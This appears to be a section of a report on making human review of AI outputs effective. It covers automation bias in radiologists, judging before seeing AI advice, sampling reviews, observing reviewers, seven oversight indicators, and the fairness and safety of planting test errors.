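There is good evidence that seeing a wrong answer can pull people towards it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced readers. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done unaided, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the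 unaided level. Correct advice raised it, so permanently hiding the AI's answer would remove that benefit.

Reviewers who are asked for their own judgement first can still use the AI's advice afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that this kind of design reduces overreliance on AI. The paper also predicts that reviewers who judge first will share fewer of the AI's mistakes, but says support for this is still indirect.

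The drawback of judging first is the time it takes. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to decide a claim from the file and one minute to look over an AI recommendation. For 2,000 claims, judging first takes at least 200 hours, while looking over the recommendations takes 33. Judging first on a random 10% and looking over the rest takes about 50 hours. The extra time is harder to avoid with drafted text, because a doctor who writes her own note first has little use for the AI's.

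Reviewing fewer outputs more carefully might catch more errors. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a hurried team that reviews everything and catches 10% of the errors will find 20. A team that reviews a random fifth of the outputs and catches 80% of the errors in it will find about 32. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar prediction about checking samples of AI actions after the fact, though nobody has tested it directly. Sampling suits decisions that an organisation can reverse, since the other four-fifths take effect without review.

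### Watching people review

Direct observation is the best check on the logs. An observer can see whether a reviewer opens the source document, asks a colleague for the answer or approves while talking on the phone. In the Sydney hospital, it took observers to discover that hardly any of the completed double-checks were independent. One hospital's figure is a poor guide to another's. Zhao and colleagues also cite a review of observational studies in which the share of doses that got the required double-check ranged from about half to almost all, depending on the setting.

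An organisation could observe 100 reviews and compare them with their log entries. If reviewers opened the source document in only 60, the organisation would know how far to trust the word "reviewed" in similar entries. The rate would probably be lower in unobserved reviews, because people tend to be more careful when watched.

Observers can't see whether a reviewer understands what is on the screen. In the simulated resuscitations, nurses missed errors even in steps they had checked. Planted errors are useful because the observer knows where the reviewer should look. Reviewers who never opened the right page may need more time or better software. Reviewers who looked at the error and missed it may need training or a clearer display.

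### Seven indicators of oversight

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes a table of seven conditions for effective human review, with ways to measure each. In simplified form, it is:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when working unaided |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields |
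| Judgement before the AI's | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first, and how often it differs from the AI's |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
| Independence from the AI's developers and operators | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt the system | Time taken to stop it in exercises, and a log of drills |

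Planted errors appear twice, under competence and vigilance, because people who can find errors in a test of skill may still miss them during routine work. Most of the other indicators measure whether good review is possible, so a team could have short queues, complete records and regular drills and still miss most errors. The paper leaves organisations to decide what score is good enough.

### Is it fair and safe to plant errors?

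Reviewers might catch planted errors only because they look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured this effect with 83 professional screeners and 600 images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without these images, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted errors in text could be more obvious, for example if a person writes them in a different style from the AI's. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes avoids that problem.

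People can also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average catch rate rose above 90%, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. In Evans and colleagues' study, which used each case only once in the clinic, no radiologist reported recognising one.

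Secret tests may damage trust, particularly if managers use them to punish people whose workload makes careful review impossible. Evans and colleagues obtained the radiologists' written consent before starting but kept the timing of the cases secret. An employer can also get consent without revealing the timing, report results by team, and respond to a low catch rate by examining the workload first. Disciplining someone for a poor score on 20 tests would also be hard to justify statistically. Some reviewers will still dislike the tests, but airport screeners get immediate feedback from theirs, which they would rarely get from real threats.

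The most serious objection is that a planted error could escape into live work. A false allergy could reach a patient's record, or a nurse could phone the patient about it. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and identification numbers and blocked them from official reports. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report, the system revealed that the case was a test. Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

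Blocking planted items can fail, so the tester should list every one and confirm its removal. If an organisation can't reliably keep tests separate from real decisions, it should use a simulation or a blind second review of real outputs, because neither adds false information to anyone's file.
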